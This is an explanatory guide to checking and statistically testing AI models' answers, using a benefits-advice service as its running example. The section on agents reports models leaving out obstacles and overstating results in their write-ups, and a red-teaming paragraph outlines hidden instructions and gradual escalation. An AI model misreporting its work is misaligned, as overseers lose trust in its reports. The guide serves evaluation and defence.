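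Newer models did somewhat better in a follow-up on 48 of the questions. When at least eight of ten replies agreed, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was wrong 20% of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 was wrong 36% of the time. All these figures come from questions that experts wrote to be difficult, and a few of the questions may have faulty answer keys, so nobody should expect error rates this high on questions about savings limits. But a model can still repeat a wrong answer on those questions. If its training text contains many old leaflets and one new page, it may well give the old limit every time.

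Rewording a question is a better check than repeating it. The science questions were multiple-choice, so Ding also shuffled the options. GPT-4.1's most common answer stayed the same across the shuffles for only 56% of questions, and a smaller version's did for only 35%. Some of the agreement between repeated answers had therefore come from the option's position in the list.

Kalai and colleagues tested the answer-twice remedy on Gemini 3 Pro, and their results give a rough value for *d*. The remedy caught roughly two in three errors and discarded about one in seven right answers. That is a respectable check for the effort of typing a question twice, as long as the adviser looks up the answer when the two responses conflict, rather than simply dropping it.

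### Ask a second model

Checking an answer with a second model from another company is less useful the more the two models make the same mistakes.

Suppose two models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent. Both are right in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of cases and both are wrong in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. If two wrong answers match one time in five, the models agree on a wrong answer in 0.2% of cases. So when they agree, they are right 81 / 81.2 = 99.8% of the time.

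Now suppose the models tend to fail on the same questions. Each is still right 90% of the time, but both are right on 87% of questions and they give the same wrong answer on 5%. When they agree, they are right on 87 out of 92 questions, or 94.6%.

| Share of all questions | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 81% | 87% |
| Only one right | 18% | 6% |
| Both wrong, different answers | 0.8% | 2% |
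| Both wrong, same answer | 0.2% | 5% |
| **Right when the two agree** | **99.8%** | **94.6%** |

Agreement between the two models cuts the chance of a wrong answer from 10% to 0.25% if their errors are independent, but only to 5.4% if the second model repeats half of the first one's mistakes. In the rule for checking, that repetition lowers *d* from 98% to 50%.

The columns differ in two ways. Both models are wrong in 7% of cases instead of 1%, and when both are wrong, their answers match five times in seven instead of one time in five. With only the first change, matching answers would be right 98.4% of the time, and with only the second, 99.1%. With both changes, the figure falls to 94.6%.

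*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often AI models make the same mistakes, comparing 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the wrong options. In a second dataset, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

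More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. After adjusting for accuracy, and for size and design where data existed, two models from the same company matched only 2 to 7 percentage points more often than two from different companies. Getting a second opinion from a rival company's model therefore adds little independence. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar pattern among models that judge other models' answers. Judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same provider, and the most informative panels mixed leading commercial models with open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run.

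Current models share even more of their errors on Colombian law. When models got a multiple-choice question wrong in the study by Manrique and colleagues, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, but Gemini 3.1 Pro alone was right on 90.5%. On 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right, but voting could not identify which one.

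Ding compared GPT-4.1 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 46 of the science questions. Both models were wrong on 14, and they chose the same wrong option on 10 of those. Chance would have produced about five such matches. The sample is small, and faulty answer keys could account for some of the matches.

All these studies used multiple-choice questions, which offer only a few wrong answers. When models write their own answers, their wrong answers should match less often. But a question about a savings limit also has only a few likely wrong answers, such as last year's limit or the limit for couples, so two models could easily give the same one.

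Asking a second model can still be a better check than asking the first one again. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) explains that repeated answers from one model reproduce its errors, while different models can outvote each other's errors if those errors are not too closely related. Agreement cannot reveal errors that all the models share. The adviser will probably get more from a second model that works from different material. If the first answered from memory, the second should search the official site.

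### Stated confidence

An assistant will usually say how sure it is if asked. The figure it gives is useful if the model is well calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right. Suppose the advice service had recorded 200 answers and grouped them by stated confidence:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 | 12 | 60% |
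| 80% | 50 | 35 | 70% |
| 95% | 130 | 104 | 80% |

This imaginary model is well calibrated at 60% and overconfident above that. An adviser who had seen the table would treat "95% sure" as 80%, and use 20% for *p* instead of 5%. The stated figure would still help her choose which answers to check, because answers with higher figures are right more often. A model that gave "75%" for every answer would be almost perfectly calibrated on these questions, since it would be right on 151 of 200, but its figure wouldn't help her choose which answers to check.

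Without such a table, a reader can't tell how much to rely on the confidence figure. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 private questions and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Two models gave better confidence figures than the human tester, but several did worse than a baseline that guessed at random and reported its true odds of being right. Newer models were not always better calibrated, so a buyer can't assume that an upgrade will make the confidence figures more reliable.

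Weak models can be far too confident. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) examined models that got only 16% to 29% of a set of ten-option questions right. Their average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points higher than their accuracy. A model that is weak on a subject may therefore sound just as sure as one that is strong on it, and a model could well be weak on one country's benefit rules.

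The fault seems to lie partly in how models report their uncertainty. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a fairly well-calibrated signal of accuracy inside the models it studied, but the models' stated confidence was almost unrelated to that signal. The researchers improved calibration four- to sevenfold by reading the signal and steering the stated confidence to match it, which a user who can see only the answer's text cannot do.

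Stated confidence comes last in the order of checks mainly because it adds no new evidence about the claim. Asking for it takes almost no effort, though, and a low figure should be taken seriously. The adviser shouldn't skip a check that the rule requires just because the figure is high.

### Which aids help people catch errors

Real users often behave less sensibly than the adviser, who has so far checked when it was worthwhile and believed what she found. In the medical trial by Bean and colleagues, people frequently had a correct condition on the screen and still left it out of their answers. Several experiments have tested aids meant to help users judge an answer.

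An aid usefully reduces overreliance if people accept fewer wrong answers without rejecting many more right ones. If it makes them suspicious of every answer, it replaces overreliance with underreliance. Researchers need to include both right and wrong answers in an experiment to tell these effects apart.

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at Australia's national science agency, asked 162 people to judge 15 answers that an AI system had supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened animals. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. The participants were in three groups of 54. One group could read the full article, another saw the three paragraphs most relevant to the answer, and the third saw an explanation written by an AI model.

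Overall accuracy differed little between the groups, and the differences could have been due to chance. But the groups differed widely in how they treated right and wrong answers, according to rough estimates based on the averages that Irons and colleagues report.

| Aid | Time per answer | Overall accuracy | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 seconds | 86% | about 26% | about 9% |
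| Three passages | 33 seconds | 83% | about 19% | about 16% |
| AI explanation | 25 seconds | 81% | about 60% | about 2% |

The AI explanation nearly halved the time it took to check an answer, but it made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers, and they accepted more than half of the wrong ones. Checking with the passages was faster than with the full article, and the passages seem to have made people slightly more suspicious of both right and wrong answers. For short facts, such as where a study took place, people were similarly accurate with all three aids. For lists and summaries, people with the full article were clearly more accurate than those with the AI explanation.

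The comparison was somewhat unfair to AI explanations. The researchers told the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, but told participants that a different AI would check whether the answer was correct. An explanation that gave the arguments for and against might have done less harm. But a user who asks an assistant "why is that right?" is also asking for a one-sided case, so the result is a good reason to ask for the passage instead.

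Other studies have found the same effect. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin reviewed experiments on reliance in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026). They concluded that explanations alone can make people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers, while cited sources and visible inconsistencies tend to make people less likely to accept wrong ones. They suggest that a source makes an answer easier to check, whereas an explanation can make it feel complete without making it easier to judge.

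Researchers have found only weak and mixed evidence that general warnings help, though they are the cheapest aid to provide. In one study, the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" made no difference to how medical students used its diagnostic advice. Telling people where a system tends to fail worked better and helped them catch errors in three kinds of task. If someone had established that the advice service's assistant often confuses the rules for couples and single people, a note on the screen saying so would probably do more good than a permanent warning that AI can be wrong.

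#### Who checks

Most of these experiments gave people the evidence, but Yazan and colleagues studied whether people look for it themselves. Their 199 participants answered six multiple-choice questions with help from a chatbot designed to be right half the time. They could also search the web or use other AI tools, and a browser extension recorded which pages they opened.

The decision to check depended mostly on the person. On ordinary websites, 82 people checked all six questions and 63 checked none. People were not measurably more likely to check the chatbot's wrong answers than its right ones. Those who generally trusted chatbots checked less. They did better when the chatbot was right and worse when it was wrong, as expected if trust simply makes people accept more answers. People who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot showed the reverse pattern, rejecting right answers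 along with wrong ones.

The experiment also varied the chatbot's tone. Some participants got a chatbot that opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis, and the others got the same information in neutral language. The warm chatbot roughly doubled the odds that a person agreed with a wrong answer. Yazan and colleagues stress this result, but the estimated effect on right answers was nearly as large and only just missed statistical significance. Warmth probably makes people more likely to accept answers in general, which is harmful when the answer is wrong, but an adviser can learn to ignore the compliments.

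The study also found that people who consulted more AI sources were more accurate, while people who visited a larger number of ordinary websites were not. This is thin evidence for asking a second chatbot instead of searching. When someone used more AI sources than usual on a question, their accuracy on that question did not improve, so the people who consult several may simply differ from those who don't. The questions also put web search at a disadvantage, because the researchers used the most common misleading answer in the search results as the chatbot's wrong answer. Searching should work much better for benefit rules, where an official page exists.

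Knowing something about AI seemed to help. People who knew terms such as "hallucination" and "token" were more likely to find the right answer when the chatbot was wrong, and did not do noticeably worse when it was right. They didn't check more often, so perhaps they were better at judging what they found. The study measured what people already knew, so it's unclear whether a training course would have the same effect.

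#### Buttons and warnings

In September 2026, Penn State University publicised an experiment on verification buttons by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar, reported in *Chat but Verify*. In the experiment, 477 people tried a health assistant that gave all of them false information. The assistant was either very conversational or less so. Participants got a small warning icon, a verification button they had to click, a button they could choose to click, or no aid.

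The conversational version made the false information more credible. One of the false claims was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026), the university's account of the study, reports that the warning icon was not enough to lower trust, which fell only among people who clicked a button. When clicking was optional, nearly half did.

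This is decent evidence that acting on a check has more effect than seeing a reminder to check. But every participant saw false information, so the experiment can't show whether the buttons made people better at judging answers or only more suspicious. The buttons might have lowered trust in true answers just as much. People who chose to click may also have been more sceptical to begin with, although this doesn't apply to those who were required to click.

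For the manager, the most promising aid in these experiments is the relevant passage from the official page, shown next to the answer with a link to the rest. A box that advisers must tick to say they have checked would be worth adding only if they had to open the page before ticking it.

### When an agent reports on its own work

Users increasingly have to check a piece of work instead of an answer. An *agent* is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, such as opening files, running programs and searching, and then reports what it did. The model generates this report in the same way as any other text, so the report can be wrong about the work.

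An AI system's answer sometimes leaves things out. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports that the company's new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than the earlier GPT-6 Astra. But in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI says that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions. Other products that use the same models may not include those instructions.

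Reports can also make results sound better than they were. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI describes asking two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. Epoch AI could tell because it could compare them with the human method, but most people who give work to an agent have no such comparison.

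Experts tend to check an AI system's answer against the original material. Hugie, Irger and colleagues (2026), in *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses*, watched ten biologists use Claude Science, an agent from Anthropic, to analyse their own images of tissue. All ten looked at images to assess its work. The agent produced 75 charts and pictures, but none was interactive, and four of the biologists switched to a separate image viewer, 17 times in total. One asked the agent to check how it had divided an image into cells. It returned static plots and counts, but the biologist wanted to see the actual cells and was looking at them in the separate viewer within five minutes.

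Checking an answer this way takes time and expertise. Eight of the ten scientists had trouble following what the agent was doing while it worked, and one needed 24 minutes after a failed first attempt to get a usable view of the data. The scientists also relied on years of experience with the tissue they study to judge whether the analysis suited the sample, which rerunning the agent's code would not have shown. The study did not set out to measure how many of the agent's errors they caught.

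An advice service can check simpler work in a similar way. Suppose an agent has updated 40 letters to clients with this year's rates and reports that the job is done. The adviser can count the finished letters in seconds to see whether any are missing, then open a few at random and compare the rates with the official page. If five of the 40 are wrong, opening five gives her about an even chance of finding at least one error, and opening ten raises it to 78%. It is also worth asking the agent to list anything it skipped or could not open, though an empty list is only weak evidence that it covered everything. If a wrong letter could cost a client $2,000, she should probably open all 40.

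## How to test a system on your own questions

The adviser can learn something about the 40 letters by opening ten of them, but the manager needs to know how often the assistant will get benefits questions wrong once a dozen staff are using it. She can find out by putting a few hundred of the service's own questions to it and counting the errors. That takes a spreadsheet and perhaps two weeks of staff time. She needs to choose the questions and decide what counts as an error before anyone reads the answers, because nobody can do either fairly afterwards.

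Official guidance follows much the same order. Both the *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), from the Singapore government agency IMDA, and *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduces draft guidance from the US standards institute NIST, start with deciding what to measure.

### Define the claim and the errors

The manager first writes down the claim she wants to test: "When our advisers ask the questions that clients bring, under this year's rules, at most 5 in 100 answers contain a material error."

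Next she defines a material error as a false statement or omission that would lead an adviser who acted on it to give a client the wrong amount, deadline or advice about whether to claim. An answer of $34 a week instead of $34.20 passes, but one that leaves out the exception for inherited money fails. She records refusals in a separate column.

She does this before anyone sees an answer, because people who have read the answers will be tempted to choose a definition that lets their favourite product pass. The definition can change the result a great deal, as it did in the European broadcasters' study. Two colleagues can test the definition on a dozen invented answers. If they often disagree, the wording needs more work.

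### Collect the questions

The questions should come from real work. The manager takes the service's enquiry log for the past six months, removes anything that identifies a client, and draws 400 questions at random. She otherwise leaves the wording unchanged, even when a question is vague ("how much can she have?"), doesn't mention whether the client lives with a partner, or suggests a wrong answer ("he's fine up to 10,000, isn't he?"). Staff who write test questions from scratch tend to include every fact the assistant needs, so it will probably do better on those questions than on real ones.

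If the log has too few questions, IMDA suggests using a small set of real ones to generate more. Generated questions can fill gaps, but the manager should report their results separately, because simulated patients were poor substitutes for real ones in the medical trial by Bean and colleagues.

An experienced adviser then writes the correct answer to each question from the official pages, and a second adviser checks it. This is the slowest step, but it matters because every mistake in the answer key will look like a mistake by the assistant. The manager doesn't show the questions to the supplier, who might otherwise adjust the product to fit them.

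### Run the test and grade it blind

The manager tests the product her advisers will use, with its system prompt, search and filters switched on. AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) argues for moving from testing models to testing whole applications, since very little hallucination may be acceptable in a healthcare application, for example. She records the date, the model's exact version, the system prompt if the supplier will share it, and whether search was on. She needs the version as well as the product's name because the supplier can change the model behind the product overnight.

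She also leaves the *temperature*, the setting that controls how random the answers are, at the value her advisers will use. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against lowering it to make answers more repeatable. Suppose a model gets one true-or-false question right 60% of the time and another right 40% of the time. At the lowest temperature, it will always get the first right and the second wrong. The score would then describe the model at a setting her advisers won't use.

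Each question goes into a new conversation, and the whole test should take no more than a few days. It helps to ask the first 20 questions again at the end, because clearly worse or better answers may mean that the supplier changed the system during the test.

The graders should not know which system wrote an answer. The manager copies all the answers into one spreadsheet, removes the product names and shuffles the rows. If she is testing only one product, she can mix in answers that her own advisers wrote to the same questions, which also gives her a human error rate for comparison. Two people grade each answer separately and a third settles disagreements. Some graders will guess the source because assistants often have a recognisable style, but they should still apply the same definition to every row. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation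 and Science, a group of government bodies, likewise recommends using the same criteria and graders for every system.

### Put an interval on the result

Suppose the graders find 12 material errors in the 400 answers, which is 3%. A different 400 questions from the same log would probably have produced a slightly different number, so the manager should report a range as well. A good choice for small percentages is the Wilson interval:

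(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the observed error rate, *n* is the number of questions, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With *p* = 0.03 and *n* = 400, the interval is (0.0348 ± 0.0174) / 1.0096, or about 1.7% to 5.2%. If she repeated the test many times with new questions, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true error rate.

Her claim was that at most 5 in 100 answers would be wrong. The observed error rate of 3% is below that, but the interval reaches 5.2%, so the test has not quite established the claim. Whether to use the assistant anyway depends on how much harm an error would do. With 15 errors in 500 answers, also 3%, the interval would have run from 1.8% to 4.9%. She has to set the number of questions before she starts, rather than add another 100 now, because a tester who keeps adding questions until the interval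 falls below 5% will sometimes pass a product whose true error rate is higher.

IMDA recommends at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. This is enough to find common faults, but not to measure a low error rate precisely. For example, if 3 of 100 answers are wrong, the measured error rate is 3%, but the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is 1.0% to 8.5%.

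The interval accounts only for chance in which questions were drawn. It doesn't cover mistakes in the answer key or lenient graders, and it applies to next year's questions only if they resemble last year's. A sample of 400 questions also gives little information about very rare failures.

### Compare two products

If a second supplier offers an assistant that it says is right 92% of the time, and the first is right 90% of the time, the manager may want to test whether the difference is real. Testing each product on its own separate set of questions requires, for each one,

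*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

questions. The 1.96 keeps false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% *power*, meaning that it will detect a real difference of this size four times in five. For 92% and 90%, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.0736 + 0.09) / 0.0004, or about 3,200 questions for each product. No advice service is going to grade 6,400 answers.

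She needs far fewer if she puts the same questions to both. With separate sets, one product may simply get the harder questions. With a shared set, a question that both products get right, or both get wrong, says nothing about which is better, so only the questions that split them matter. If *d* is the share of questions that exactly one product gets right, the formula becomes

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*d* − (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²) / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

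Suppose only the better product is right on 4% of questions and only the other is right on 2%. Then *d* is 6%, and the manager needs about 1,170 questions. If the two products made their errors independently, *d* would be 16.4% and she would need 3,200 again. She needs fewer because the same questions tend to be hard for both products, which Miller expects even of unrelated models.

With her 400 questions, she could reliably detect a gap of about 3.4 points. With a gap of two points, one product would be right on 16 questions that the other got wrong, and wrong on 8 that the other got right. Tossing a coin 24 times gives a split at least that uneven about 15% of the time, so she shouldn't pay extra for the apparent winner.

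A user who tests five products has ten pairs to compare, and one pair may well seem to differ just by luck. The Python library *evalci* (2026) corrects for this across all the pairs, including any the user might prefer not to report.

### Ask the same question again

So far you have asked the assistant each question once. Answers vary from run to run, so you can't tell from one wrong answer whether the assistant gets that question wrong every time or only sometimes.

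One assistant with a 3% error rate might always be wrong on the same 12 of the 400 questions and always right on the rest. Another might have a 3% chance of error on every question, every time. After one run, their results would look the same. After five runs, both would have made about 60 errors in 2,000 answers, but the first would have made them on 12 questions and the second on about 56. The first probably lacks a page or has an old one, so the manager can warn staff about those topics. With the second, asking each question twice would catch nearly every error.

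Miller separates the two kinds of variation in a formula. If *B* is the variance between questions (how much the chance of a right answer differs from one question to the next), *W* is the average variance between runs of the same question, and each of *n* questions gets *K* runs, then

variance of the average score = (*B* + *W*/*K*) / *n*

Repeating questions shrinks only the second term, and only new questions reduce the rest of the variance. In Miller's example, where difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to trivial, running each question twice cuts the total variance by a third, and running it four times cuts it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds.

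A common mistake is to treat 2,000 answers as 2,000 questions. The Wilson interval for 60 errors in 2,000 is 2.3% to 3.8%. That is right for the second assistant but much too narrow for the first, whose interval is still 1.7% to 5.2% because its five runs added no information. Including several rewordings of one question, or several questions about one client, causes the same problem. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error, the usual measure of uncertainty in an average, was three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent. Treating each question, or each client, as one unit when calculating the interval avoids this mistake.

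Asking each question several times can also make it possible to detect much smaller differences between models. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of a programming test with 164 questions, on which two models each solve about half. If a researcher compares only their overall scores, the models must differ by 11 points for the gap to be statistically significant. Comparing them question by question lowers this threshold to 8 points, and averaging over repeated answers as well lowers it to between 2 and 4. Across many tests, Wang found that variation between a model's answers to the same question usually added more noise to these question-by-question comparisons than variation between questions did.

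#### Ten identical prompts

A study that made the news in March 2026 shows both kinds of variation. In *Unstable Intelligence*, Cicek, Ulu and colleagues (2025) took 719 hypotheses from 127 business research papers and asked ChatGPT ten times, in identical words, whether each was true or false. Washington State University publicised the results in *AI gets a D*, and HealthDay reported them without saying which version of ChatGPT the researchers had used. They used GPT-3.5 in mid-2024 and GPT-5 mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, in mid-2025, and both are now well out of date.

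GPT-5 mini was right 80% of the time on average. It was right all ten times on 72.9% of the hypotheses, wrong all ten times on 13.9%, and inconsistent on the other 13.2%. The hypotheses it always got wrong account for about 70% of its wrong answers, and asking again would not have exposed those errors. The coverage stressed the inconsistency, which accounts for the other 30% or so.

Newer evidence suggests that the mix depends on the task. NIST's *New Report*, from February 2026, analyses 22 leading models and describes two sets of questions on which a group of them scored about 83%. One set had word problems about simple tables, and the other asked whether arguments were logically valid. Compared with the logic questions, the models' answers to the table problems were more consistent when a question was repeated, but their results varied more between questions. A user therefore can't tell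 from an average of 83% whether a second try is likely to help.

The manager doesn't need to repeat every question. Running all 400 questions once and a random 100 of them five times would give her a fair idea of which kind of error she has.

### Let a model do the grading

If two people each grade the same 400 answers at five minutes per answer, the work takes about 67 hours in total. Many testers therefore have another AI model grade the answers against the answer key. This model makes mistakes, which can badly distort the measured error rate when the true rate is low.

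To correct for them, the manager needs to know how often the grader flags wrong answers (its *sensitivity*) and how often it passes right ones (its *specificity*). She can estimate both by having people grade a sample of the same answers. Then

true rate = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the grader flags 10% of all answers as wrong. In the sample that people checked, it flagged 90% of the wrong answers and 5% of the right ones, so its sensitivity is 0.90 and its specificity is 0.95. The corrected error rate is (0.10 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.05 / 0.85, or 5.9%.

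Out of 1,000 answers, about 59 are wrong, and the grader flags 53 of them. It also flags 5% of the 941 right answers, which is 47, so nearly half of the 100 flagged answers are right. With this grader, the raw figure overstates the error rate of any assistant that is wrong less than a third of the time and understates it for any that is wrong more often.

The correction has long been used in medical screening, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a way to calculate an interval for the corrected figure. The interval can be wide. If people had checked the grader on 50 wrong answers and 200 right ones, and the grader had then marked 400 answers, the 5.9% would have an interval of about 1% to 11%. Having the grader mark 10,000 answers would narrow this only to about 2% to 9%, because the remaining uncertainty is about the grader's accuracy.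 If people had graded the 400 answers themselves and found 24 errors, the interval would have been 4.1% to 8.8%.

So an AI grader is a poor way to measure a low error rate unless people have checked its grades on a large sample. It works better as a screen, where the manager can have people regrade everything it flags and a random sample of what it passes. In the example, they would find 53 of the 59 errors by regrading the 100 flagged answers out of 1,000, and the random sample would give a rough idea of how many errors were left.

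The correction can also fail when the manager compares two products. A grader may catch one product's errors more easily than the other's, perhaps because the writing is plainer. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had AI graders mark two small models on biology questions. For one grader, the formula's denominator, sensitivity plus specificity minus one, was 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on the other's. Dividing by 0.09 magnifies any mistake about elevenfold. In one case Fiedler found, correcting both models' scores with the same set of human grades gave the wrong winner with high confidence. The manager should check the grader separately on each product.

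The choice of grader also affects the result. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, had three AI graders judge the safety of 141 answers. Differences between the graders accounted for 44% of the variance in the overall result, while the wording of the grading prompt alone accounted for almost none. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) tested graders on a different kind of task and found that the prompt did matter. Changing the temperature moved scores by at most 0.6 points, but changing the format of the prompt moved them by more than 5, at least for one pairing of grader and model. Adding a second grader from another company probably matters more than the choice of prompt, but the manager should also settle on one grading prompt and keep it.

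### Test for harm

Enquiries where a bad answer would do the most damage are rare. A random sample of 400 might include one client who mentions suicide, or none. The manager therefore needs a second set of questions made up of these high-risk cases, and should report its results separately.

For some questions, the right response is to warn, refer or decline. One client may write that she has no food for her children until Friday, another may ask whether her ex-partner will see her new address on the claim, and a third may ask how to appeal when the deadline is tomorrow. Before the test, an adviser writes down what an acceptable answer to each must contain, such as the number of a crisis line or an instruction to speak to a person today. An answer that only tells the first client about payment dates would fail the test, even if the dates were correct.

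Each of these questions should have a similar but harmless counterpart. "What happens to my benefit if my husband dies?" is a routine enquiry, and an assistant that answers it with only a helpline number is being too cautious. IMDA recommends testing for this too. An assistant can get a perfect safety score by refusing everything, so the manager should report missed warnings and needless refusals side by side. With 50 questions of each kind, four missed warnings would be a miss rate of 8%, with a 95% confidence interval from 3% to 19%.

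People should grade these answers themselves. In Messing's study, the AI graders agreed on most answers but disagreed on the borderline ones, where they had to decide whether a refusal was adequate.

The manager also needs someone to try to provoke harmful answers, which testers call *red teaming*. A colleague might spend an afternoon trying to get advice on hiding savings from the benefits office, or details of another client's case. She could upload a letter that contains a hidden instruction to the assistant, or start with innocent questions and work up to a harmful one over ten messages, because some systems refuse at first but answer later. IMDA advises choosing testers with varied backgrounds and arranging support for them, since the material can be distressing.

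Larger organisations automate this testing. The company Prism Eval tested Changi Airport's customer chatbot with a program that writes a prompt, scores the reply and rewrites the prompt until it gets past the chatbot's safeguards. A small advice service can ask whether its supplier has run similar tests and what the supplier found.

A successful attack proves that a fault exists, but the share of attacks that succeed depends on the attackers' skill and persistence, so it is not an error rate. Harm can also occur without an attack. In late 2024, experts from nine Asian countries tested AI models for cultural bias for IMDA and its partners, and found it in everyday use as well as in hostile prompts. The manager can check for this by asking the same question twice and changing only the client's name or sex. If the advice changes and the rules don't justify the change, she has found a fault that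 a count of errors could easily miss.

### Look behind the average

Suppose 20 of the manager's 400 questions concerned clients who had just separated from a partner, and 8 of the 12 errors were among them. The assistant was then wrong on 40% of those questions and about 1% of the rest. The interval for the 40% is wide, from 22% to 61%, but even its lower end is over four times the upper end of the overall interval. An assistant can often be wrong about a small group of clients without raising its overall error rate much, and the clients in this group may have just lost half their household income.

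In the WSU study, GPT-5 mini was right 80% of the time overall but only 16.4% of the time on hypotheses that the research had not supported. It mostly answered "true". For the overall average to reach 80%, at most about 24% of the hypotheses can have been unsupported, so a program that always answered "true" would have scored at least 76%. That is a higher baseline than the 50% that Cicek and colleagues assumed for guessing when they adjusted the 80% down to 60%. The model's tendency to answer "true" is another reason for advisers to leave any figure they hope to confirm out of their questions.

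The manager should list the groups she cares about before the test, because anyone who searches through enough groups afterwards will find one where the system did badly by chance. If she notices a group in the results that wasn't on her list, she should test it again on fresh questions. For rare groups, she can collect extra questions and then weight each group by its share of real enquiries when she calculates the overall error rate. If she asked 100 questions about recent separations and found 40 errors, the overall rate would still be 0.05 × 40% + 0.95 × 1%, or about 3%, because those clients bring only 5% of the enquiries.

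### Common mistakes

Most of these mistakes leave traces in a test report, whether the manager's own or a supplier's.

| Mistake | How it shows |
|---|---|
| Defining errors after reading the answers | The report has no definition, or one with oddly specific exceptions |
| Writing tidy questions | Every question includes all the facts, and none suggests a wrong answer |
| Letting the supplier adjust the product to the test | The score rises on the old questions but not on new ones |
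| Changing the version partway through | Errors bunch together in one part of the run |
| Leaving out refusals and failed runs | The results cover fewer answers than there were questions |
| Counting repeats as new questions | The report gives the number of answers but not of different questions |
| Trusting an unchecked AI grader | Nobody regraded a sample, or the corrected error rate is below zero |
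| Picking the best of many products | The winner does worse on fresh questions |
| Reporting only an average | There is no breakdown by topic or type of client |

The formula can produce an error rate below zero. If the grader flags only 3% of answers, and the manager believes that it wrongly flags 5% of right ones, the corrected rate is −2.4%. This happens either by chance or because her estimate of the grader's mistakes doesn't fit these answers.

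The manager can also check how reliable her graders are. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a null test, which compares two samples from the same model, so any difference it finds must be false. She could similarly enter one product twice under different labels and see whether her graders prefer one of them. She could also add 20 answers with material errors she has planted. If the graders catch only 15, the true number of errors in her 400 answers is probably nearer 16 than 12.

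## Why a good test result does not settle the matter

Suppose the manager's assistant made 12 errors in her 400 questions, but none of its answers was dangerous, such as one that put a client's address in a letter to another client. Her dozen advisers will read perhaps 30,000 answers over the next year, and she would like to conclude that none of those will be dangerous either. The test supports that conclusion less than it seems to. A bigger test helps with the statistical problems, but other problems, such as a model's ability to recognise a test, can spoil a test of any size.

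### Failures too rare to see

If a system fails on a share *p* of questions, the chance that *n* independent answers contain no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value that makes this chance 5%. For small *p*, the bound is very close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 400 answers with no failures, the manager can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below 3/400, or 0.75%. At that rate, her staff would get 225 misdirected addresses a year.

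| True failure rate | Chance that 400 answers are all clean | Clean answers needed to show a lower rate | Grading time at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2% | 300 | 25 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 67% | 3,000 | 250 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 96% | 30,000 | 2,500 hours |
| 1 in 10 million | 99.996% | 30 million | 2.5 million hours |

A failure rate of 1 in 10 million would hardly matter to the advice service, which would fail less than once every 300 years on average. But an assistant that gives a billion answers a day would fail 100 times a day at that rate, and one person would need about 1,500 years to grade the number of answers needed to rule out that rate.

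The rule of three also assumes that the graders notice every failure. If they catch only half, the bound doubles. The rule assumes independent answers too, but many published test sets consist of variations on a few templates. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the usual rough correction, which divides the number of prompts by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*, where *m* is the number of prompts per template and *ρ* is the correlation between answers to prompts from the same template. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. A set of 520 prompts then counts as about 153 independent ones, and the bound rises from 0.6% to roughly 2%.

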